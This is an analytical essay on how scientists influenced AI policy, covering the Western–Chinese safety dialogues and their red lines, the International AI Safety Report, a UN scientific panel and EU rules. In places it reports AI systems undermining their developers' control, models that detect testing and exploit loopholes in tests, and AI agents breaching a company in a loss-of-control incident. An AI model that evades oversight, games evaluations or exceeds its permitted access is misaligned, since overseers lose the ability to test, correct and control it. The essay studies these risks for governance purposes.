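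The closest thing to a binding rule in 2023 was President Biden's executive order of 30 October in the United States. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No company had used that much computing power for a model at the time. The order also told agencies that fund life-science research to take steps against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials.

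The extinction-risk statement cannot be credited with this reporting duty. ITPro Today reported that the order dealt mainly with bias, job losses and national security, and contrasted it with Sunak's talk of doomsday. The duty more closely resembles the pause letter's demand for tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, although the resemblance does not show that officials took the idea from the letter. The statement therefore did not reach the fifth level, binding rules. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. He could do this alone because Congress had never written the reporting duty into law.

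## Did dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists affect policy?

Since October 2023, a group of Western and Chinese scientists has met five times, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), to agree on what governments should do about the gravest risks from AI. IDAIS is a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk without speaking for their governments. On Haas's theory, such talks could affect policy if the scientists came to share one account of the problem and each group then persuaded its own government. Something like this seems to have happened with nuclear weapons, though historians dispute how much the scientists contributed.

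### The arms-control precedent

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American physicists, economists and strategists worked out how two enemies could make nuclear war less likely by agreement. They argued that neither side gains by striking first if the other can always strike back. Missile defences upset this balance, because a country that could shield its cities might think it could survive a war, and its rival would build more missiles to be sure of getting through. Both countries would be safer if they left their cities open to attack. Most senior American officers found such theories odd.

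Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) follows this idea to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The experts won over their own government first. Some advised the president, including Jerome Wiesner of the President's Science Advisory Committee. He wrote that an earlier study of American defences had convinced him that nobody could really protect the population in a nuclear war. The US government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, which spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty embodied them.

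Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as similar to the Pugwash conferences, which it credits with influence on the ABM Treaty and several other agreements. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on eminent people from East and West to meet and warn of the nuclear danger. About thirty scientists did so in 1957 at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the third IDAIS meeting, so he has an interest in the comparison.

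The treaty is good evidence that experts supplied the idea, since few governments would think of leaving their cities undefended without a theory that recommended it. It is weaker evidence of Pugwash's influence, because American negotiators could make the same argument to Soviet officials directly. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also argues that the search for a stable nuclear balance cannot by itself explain the talks. In his account, the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance because both feared those challenges could lead to war. If he is right, the scientists gave the two governments a way to do something they already had reasons to do.

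### Five meetings

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first IDAIS meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

| Meeting | Dates | Main concern | Main requests |
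|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Red lines for AI systems, registration of advanced models |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | An international body, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
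| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Red lines that others can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing before release, limits on access, screening of synthetic DNA |

The scientists met near Oxford the day before the Bletchley summit opened, and asked in general terms for international coordination. In Beijing they proposed rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

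1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these.

The signers included Geoffrey Hinton; Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. They wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

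The red lines are hard to enforce. For example, no regulator has a way to measure when an AI system has "unduly" increased its power. In Venice, the scientists proposed checking compliance with early-warning thresholds, capability levels that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited tests. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system's design makes harm unlikely, and governments could require independent experts to approve the case before training continued.

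The Venice group also wanted states to be able to check each other through outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Satellites could count missile launchers during the Cold War, but they can't show what a data centre is computing. Dong's Tsinghua article, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, explains that inspectors would need to test a system without learning the company's trade secrets or getting hold of the model itself. She wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to solve this together. The Venice signatories asked for funding to research verification methods, which suggests that the methods were not ready.

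The signatories in Venice were also closer to governments. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; two Singaporeans with official responsibilities for AI; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

The scientists were more alarmed by July 2025, when they wrote in Shanghai that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The scientists again asked for red lines, but now wanted them to be "verifiable".

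The London meeting focused on how people might misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell among the signatories, and its *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected criminals, terrorists and others with very limited resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They mentioned loss of control mainly as a further danger the world should prepare for.

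This change of subject probably made agreement easier. A red line on self-improvement would restrict the companies each country hopes will win, whereas neither government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen. In separate talks in Beijing in November 2025, Chinese experts and NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also called for more cooperation to stop non-state actors misusing modern biology. Cameron's account of the Cold War fits this pattern, since two leading powers may cooperate most readily to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else.

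### Signs of influence in Chinese policy

IDAIS gained access to the Chinese government. According to the organisers, the scientists presented their Beijing statement to senior officials, who responded enthusiastically. They met officials again in Shanghai. Around the same time, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings mention safety but do not specify the risks discussed.

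It is harder to show that this access changed policy, because Chinese officials were talking about human control of AI before the dialogues began. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, describes ethical norms that the science ministry published in 2021, which included a call to keep AI always under human control. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 collection of encouraging statements). IDAIS therefore can't have introduced the idea, though it may have made it more respectable or more precise.

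In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the party's Third Plenum set out economic and social plans for the next five years. One goal was "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for safety also means security, and the plenum did not specify which risks it meant. It listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests it had serious risks in mind, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Later, an official from Jiangsu province called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large models controllable. His article shows that at least one official interpreted the goal as the scientists would have liked, but it isn't evidence that the scientists had suggested the goal.

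China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more specific. A national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it. The first version mentioned the danger that AI might one day escape human control, and the second added a principle on preventing this. The Venice meeting ended the day before the first version came out, too late to have shaped it, but the Beijing red lines had been public for six months. Version 2.0 came out less than two months after the Shanghai meeting, which also left the committee little time to take up the meeting's proposals.

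The best evidence that the problem reached the top of the government is the Politburo's second study session on AI, held in April 2025. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and plans for monitoring, warning and emergency response. The engineer Zheng Nanning briefed the members. IDAIS does not list him as a signatory, and before the session he had not spoken publicly about the dangers of frontier AI, but that July he warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. He may have picked up the concern from the scientists' network or reached it independently.

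In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for similar monitoring, warning and emergency systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Loss of control was therefore on the agenda of China's top leadership, but the speech does not show who put it there.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists' influence is easier to see in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities, laboratories and research centres that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of well-connected experts built it after Britain and the United States announced their institutes in late 2023.

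The idea of a national institute surfaced publicly in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Comments there by the physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, led several Chinese panellists to welcome it. The Third Plenum encouraged the panellists the next month. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit.

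The association's founders were well placed to influence policy. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside government, and chaired the advisory body that wrote the 2021 norms. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance, and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Yao has more prestige than formal authority. He leads an institute and a college at Tsinghua, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Fu Ying, who announced the association in Paris, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All four had signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

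Haas predicted that members of an epistemic community gain influence by taking official posts. In China, several of the scientists had influence before the dialogues began. Xue was advising the science ministry two years before IDAIS existed, so the dialogues cannot have given him that position. IDAIS may have given more detailed proposals to people whom officials already listened to.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris supports this reading. It called for scientists and governments to build "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to set "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems. Five months earlier, the Venice signatories asked for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. The Paris document also called for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", while the Beijing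 signatories had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the Paris document is even closer to the Beijing wording, because it uses a word meaning "distribution" where the English has "proliferation".

These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Xue's institute and another that Yao leads co-hosted the Paris event, so the same people could easily have carried the wording from one text to the other. The shared wording is the most direct trace of IDAIS in the work of a body with government support. However, the text is that body's own proposal, and the Chinese government has not committed to it.

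In June 2025, CnAISDA also had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff. Its website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad. Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement, so the study's account of a victory for concerned scientists needs some caution, though Singer and colleagues openly acknowledge these limits.

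An official first confirmed the government's support in July 2025, when CnAISDA ran a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the session, CnAISDA released a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Five companies joined the original seventeen, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The commitments include preventing risks in "frontier fields" but do not define those risks, and nobody can compel the companies to keep them.

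Researchers have gone further than the government. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had just co-hosted IDAIS, published a risk framework with Concordia AI. It covers deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that does its own research, a list similar to the Beijing red lines. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models against its warning levels. A government that wanted to enforce red lines could start from this work, though China had no such binding rules when Singer and colleagues wrote.

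### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a rare shared commitment on AI by the two leaders, and MIRI cites it as one sign that China is willing to cooperate.

The content of the November 2024 agreement did not come from IDAIS. None of the five Beijing red lines covers nuclear command, and the closest one concerns AI that helps people design weapons. The American position also predated the dialogues. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. It is unclear why China agreed.

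Other unofficial talks are a more likely source of expert influence than IDAIS. Fu Ying leads a Tsinghua centre that has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. Participants in those discussions could have learned that each government would accept such a promise and passed that on. But Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) mentions that the governments also held official meetings on AI that spring. No published record shows which conversations mattered, and the negotiating papers will probably stay closed for years.

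The promise also required little of either president, because letting a machine decide on nuclear war would mean giving up the most important power of the office. The two also did not agree on any way to inspect each other's command systems. On the scale of influence, the statement counts as agreed text, and the experts' role in it is a guess.

### Domestic aims, selected signatories and Washington

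China's own aims could explain most of these changes. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative eleven days before the Oxford meeting. At home, the government mostly wanted growth and control of information. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, deal mainly with politically sensitive content, and officials softened the draft to encourage innovation.

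But CnAISDA's founders chose to talk about catastrophic risks, which they did not need to do to gain international standing. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control, and China could have gained the same standing with an institute for deepfakes and privacy. Instead, its representatives presented a text about "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", most likely because scientists who worried about those risks wrote it. Domestic aims explain why Beijing wanted a body of this kind, and the scientists' influence explains much of its vocabulary, but neither has yet led to a rule that would slow a Chinese company down.

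Another objection is that the organisers chose people who already agreed. Eleven people signed all of the first three statements, and two of them run the Safe AI Forum. Yann LeCun is not on the lists. Chinese professors who sign may also be passing on a message the state has approved, because university presidents in China are generally party officials and research priorities there follow national goals. Chatham House warns, as Haas did, that policymakers can use experts for their own ends.

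The objection is right about consensus, because the statements do not show what Chinese or Western experts in general believe. Even Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a minority voice in Chinese AI policy. The objection is weaker against the claim of influence, since an epistemic community consists of people who agree, and approved participants can take ideas back to officials more easily than dissidents can.

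The signatories also disagree about open models, which anyone can download. When Fu announced CnAISDA, she defended these models against Bengio's warnings that they could become catastrophic. China has many of the leading developers of open models, yet Yao and Zhang later signed the London statement, which describes delays before release as "particularly important" for such models. Those delays would burden Chinese companies, so the two signatures are harder to dismiss as a message from the state.

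The most serious objection is that the dialogues had no comparable effect in Washington. IDAIS lists no serving US official among the signatories of its first three statements, and it reports no meetings with the American government like those in Beijing and Shanghai. The Trump administration's shift in emphasis from safety to opportunity in 2025 made an effect less likely. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders signed the Beijing and Venice statements, is on a US trade blacklist, and some American legislators have proposed restricting AI research with China. Zeng and Xue appeared on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, but he has little influence over the administration.

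Defenders of IDAIS can fairly reply that fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty, although the London signatories expected dangerous capabilities to spread within one year. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but a summer of serious AI incidents explains the agreement more simply than the scientists' statements do.

The order of events also differs this time. Adler's arms controllers had persuaded Washington before their ideas shaped a treaty with Moscow. The AI scientists have found officials more receptive in Beijing than in Washington, but Chinese officials who accept their red lines must still decide whether to impose them on Chinese companies while Washington imposes nothing similar on American ones.

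## Has the International AI Safety Report influenced governments?

The scientists in the IDAIS meetings had to seek out officials themselves, whereas ministers at Bletchley asked for the International AI Safety Report. The report is a scientific assessment, an organised review of the evidence that experts write for governments. If expert agreement changes what states want, as Haas predicted, we should see it in this case. The experts gained access to about thirty governments at once, but there is little evidence that any of those governments decided something differently as a result.

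### How the report is made

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report from the beginning. Under rules that the UK government drew up in early 2024, he has the final say on its scope, writers and wording, so no government can strike out a sentence. A UK government press release named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the report's guiding principles. But the UK did not copy the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

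The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has more than thirty writers, most of them at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. According to the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to accept. The report contains no specific policy recommendations.

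That rule lets people who disagree about policy work on the same text. Two prominent sceptics worked on the 2026 edition, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. The British rules, as the UK government (2024) summarised them, also require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views. Like the Singapore Consensus, the report leaves out the shared policy goal that Haas required.

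The advisory panel is closer to government than its technical role suggests. On a UK government list from July 2025, roughly half of the countries' nominees were officials or government advisers, including France's national coordinator for AI, Canada's chief science adviser and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. According to the list, members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. Haas expected experts to gain influence by moving into government posts, whereas here governments have sent their own staff to join the experts. That could work nearly as well, since an official who has spent months reading drafts can explain them to a minister, although the official still answers to the ministry.

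The four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting also all work on the report, Bengio as chair and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. China's nominee in 2025 was Zeng Yi, one of the founders of CnAISDA. If Chinese policy moved towards the experts' views, it would be hard to tell which of the two projects had helped.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

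The team has produced five publications in less than two years.

| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris summit |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Advances in AI capabilities |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Delhi summit |

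Britain planned only two publications, both in 2024, but the final one was delayed to January 2025. Within nine months, the writers had decided that a yearly report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced the October update, which was meant to give policymakers evidence in time to use it.

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and his colleagues thought careful analysis would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and they wanted to complement a new UN panel with a wider remit. They also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ranging from stagnation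 to faster progress than today's.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say their evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for risks that may come from future systems they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They cannot yet predict whether AI tools that find software vulnerabilities will help attackers or defenders more, although in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody knows how far the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials would still stop an attacker.

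Testing has also become less informative because models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could therefore pass despite having a dangerous ability.

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

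This is a fair description of the problem, but it can support almost any policy. Sunak gave weight to the danger of acting early when he declined to legislate in 2023. A minister who wanted strict rules could cite the danger of waiting with equal justification. The ozone treaty dealt with this by setting provisional limits and a fixed date for reviewing them. For AI, companies and governments can make "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take specified precautions if a model reaches a specified level of ability. The 2026 edition describes these commitments, but its writers cannot recommend that governments adopt them.

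The dilemma also applies to the report itself, whose findings can become outdated. The 2026 edition, which used evidence published before December 2025, discussed loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path back. It said that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In September 2026 the UN's panel, which Bengio co-chairs, examined a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer and concluded that the main conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system.

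The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The UN panel counts a situation as loss of control if people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a lower bar than having no clear way to regain control. Still, a minister who read only the February report would have been more reassured in August than the facts justified.

### The missing American signature

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Its nominee was on the panel list in July 2025, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still listed thirty countries on the panel that November. The February edition lists twenty-nine, with only the United States missing from the original thirty. Bengio confirmed at the time that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to endorse the final one.

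It is unclear why. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The administration had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, so it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general rather than objecting to the text. Officials had commented on drafts, which points slightly towards a late political decision, though they may also have disliked what they read.

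The US withdrawal did little damage to the report's content. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon helped to write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. Panel members do not endorse the text anyway. But they are supposed to bring the findings to their governments, and nobody in Washington now has that job. This matters because Haas's theory depends on people in that role, and because companies under US jurisdiction build many of the most capable models.

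### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, studied why scientific advice on environmental problems sometimes leads to action but often does not. They concluded that advice is more likely to have an effect when its audience sees it as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice bears on choices that decision makers face and arrives in time. Credible advice rests on adequate evidence and argument. Legitimate advice comes from a process that people see as fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values and interests. Efforts to raise one of these qualities often lower another.

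The International AI Safety Report does best on credibility. More than a hundred experts contributed, including sceptics, and the report explains where the evidence is weak. The most serious limit is that, as the report acknowledges, AI companies have reasons to withhold important information, so even these experts cannot see everything that the companies' own staff can.

Bengio's other activities may also reduce the report's credibility with governments that dislike regulation. In April 2026, two months after publishing a report without recommendations, he signed the IDAIS declaration in London, which asked for a "legal compact". On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He does try to keep the roles apart. In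 an interview with the AI policy newsletter Transformer, he argued for an international agreement only after saying that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. A minister who opposes such an agreement might not care about the distinction.

The report is weaker on legitimacy, mostly because Britain has such a large role in it. The panel consists of countries that Britain invited to Bletchley, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. The British Crown owns the 2026 edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat. None of the eighteen companies that reviewed the text is Chinese, although China has a seat on the panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al.) credits the project with achieving a great deal in a short time but criticises its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short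 initial mandate.

Britain later extended the mandate, but the writers then narrowed the scope further. Cash and his colleagues described this kind of trade-off. A report on emerging risks is more useful to a government that worries about the most advanced models than to governments in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI and where bias or access may matter more than loss of control.

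The report's main weakness is salience, although its writers try to increase it by publishing before each summit. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) presented the new edition as a basis for discussion in Delhi, but the summit required nothing beyond discussion. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* attributes the summits' limited effect on policy to informal governance, agendas that each host sets and an ad hoc secretariat. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from Delhi, though he hoped for informal coordination.

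The rule against recommendations also makes the report somewhat less salient, since ministers mostly want to know what to do. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation, whatever their views on policy. That is sensible advice, but a government can follow it for years without adopting any regulation. However, if the report had proposed regulation, opponents could have attacked it, and governments might have refused to nominate anyone to its panel.

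### What governments have done with it

An assessment influences governments in the sense Haas's theory requires only if officials decide something differently because of it. They can publish it, cite it in a document they would have written anyway, or borrow its terms without changing any decision.

Most of what governments have visibly done with the report is publish it. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) makes the report available through a government website and names the Australians who contributed to it, and its *Second key update* (2025) does the same for the November update. The panel's members are meant to arrange this. Publishing the findings makes them easier for Australian officials to find, but does not show that any official acted on them.

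Ministers have also borrowed the report's terms. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, singled out dangerous-capability thresholds and if-then commitments in his foreword to the 2026 edition. Those ideas come from the AI safety field, and he repeated them even though his government had renamed its summit after "impact". He also tied safety in the Global South to inclusion, open models, and fair access to data and computing power. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in his foreword that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and help people adopt it. Both ministers presented the findings as support for their governments' existing policies, and neither promised a new measure.

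The 2026 edition notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. The report is describing these laws, which is not evidence that it influenced them. The European Union had been working on its AI law for years before the first edition. The safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025 stem more directly from the pledge that companies made at the Seoul summit. The interim report came out days before the summit, probably too late to have shaped the pledge, although officials who had read its drafts might have used them.

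Governments' internal use of the report is much harder to judge. An adviser who uses Bengio's report to talk a minister out of a bad idea leaves little trace, as was true of the cetologists who helped to rule out extreme options. The public evidence supports the claim that the report had access to governments and, more weakly, that it influenced the agenda, since it kept frontier risks in front of summits whose hosts preferred other subjects. The evidence does not show influence on agreed text, because no government adopted the report. According to its disclaimer, the report may not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

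### Assessments with a treaty behind them

The Montreal Protocol's expert panels had a major advantage over Bengio's panel, because they reported to governments that the treaty already required to review their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments had not agreed on a danger level for AI models, and even if they had, a finding in the February 2026 report that a model had passed it would not have required any government to meet or vote.

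The lack of a treaty is only part of the explanation. Ozone scientists helped negotiators before there was a protocol by estimating what each proposed limit would achieve. AI experts cannot do the same. Nobody can calculate how much a three-month delay before release would lower the chance of loss of control, and Vaishnaw notes in the foreword that there are few quantitative benchmarks for managing AI's risks. Governments bound by a treaty would still lack a basis for choosing one limit over another.

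### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has tried to fix the legitimacy problem. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts from all regions, to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel reports to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all 193 member states, including those Britain did not invite to Bletchley.

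The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva. It covers seven areas, including economic effects, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

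In its own version of the evidence dilemma, the panel warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio's other report also mentions the harm that acting too early could do, which the UN panel's summary leaves out, so the UN version leans towards action. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait", according to a UN transcript. As a politician he can say so, but the change of emphasis makes it easier for a reluctant government to treat the panel as an advocate.

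The panel can also respond faster. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group report twice a year, in addition to an annual report. The panel now publishes thematic briefs as well as its annual report. It released the first, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes current safeguards as "unravelling" but declines to predict a severe loss of control.

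The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed the declaration's call to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The IDAIS scientists had asked for something very similar in Venice two years earlier. Diplomats must have drafted the declaration before the brief came out, so the brief cannot have inspired it, but the experts' earlier work may have supplied some of the ideas.

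The UN panel's reports are still only a starting point for discussion, because states in the Global Dialogue have not promised to review any rule in response to them. The panel's next annual report is due before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley will be held in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Governments will have two occasions to hear from scientists within about two months, but they will not be obliged to decide anything at either.

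## Where have expert warnings about AI become binding law?

By the end of 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that put duties on companies building the most capable AI models. AI safety experts helped shape or promote all three, though they got much less than they asked for. Britain gave the experts more access than any other government did, but had no such law.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

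The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation through codes of conduct. An interviewee in Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said companies also tried to raise the proposed computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached that December.

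Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Unless the model is open source and meets certain conditions, its provider must document it and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also try to provoke failures and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Developers who release such a model openly still have these additional duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement.

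The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's executive order. Researchers on AI governance had been proposing such thresholds for international agreements. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Trager and others for a limit of 10^24. The researchers wanted to give regulators a first filter based on computing power because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and is easier to count, but they did not claim that it measures danger.

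Recital 110 of the final Act also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control, which governments had agreed at the summit five weeks before the December deal. The safety field's vocabulary therefore passed from a declaration into a law, though recitals are part of the explanatory preamble and only guide interpretation, without creating duties. The EU had already decided to legislate, so this is evidence that experts influenced what the law covered, not that they caused it.

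### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough or when a model is too dangerous to release. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft a code of practice that would fill in these details.

Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing risks. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the interim International AI Safety Report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British AI Safety Institute. Rishi Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS to organise scientific consensus on AI policy, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in the consultations.

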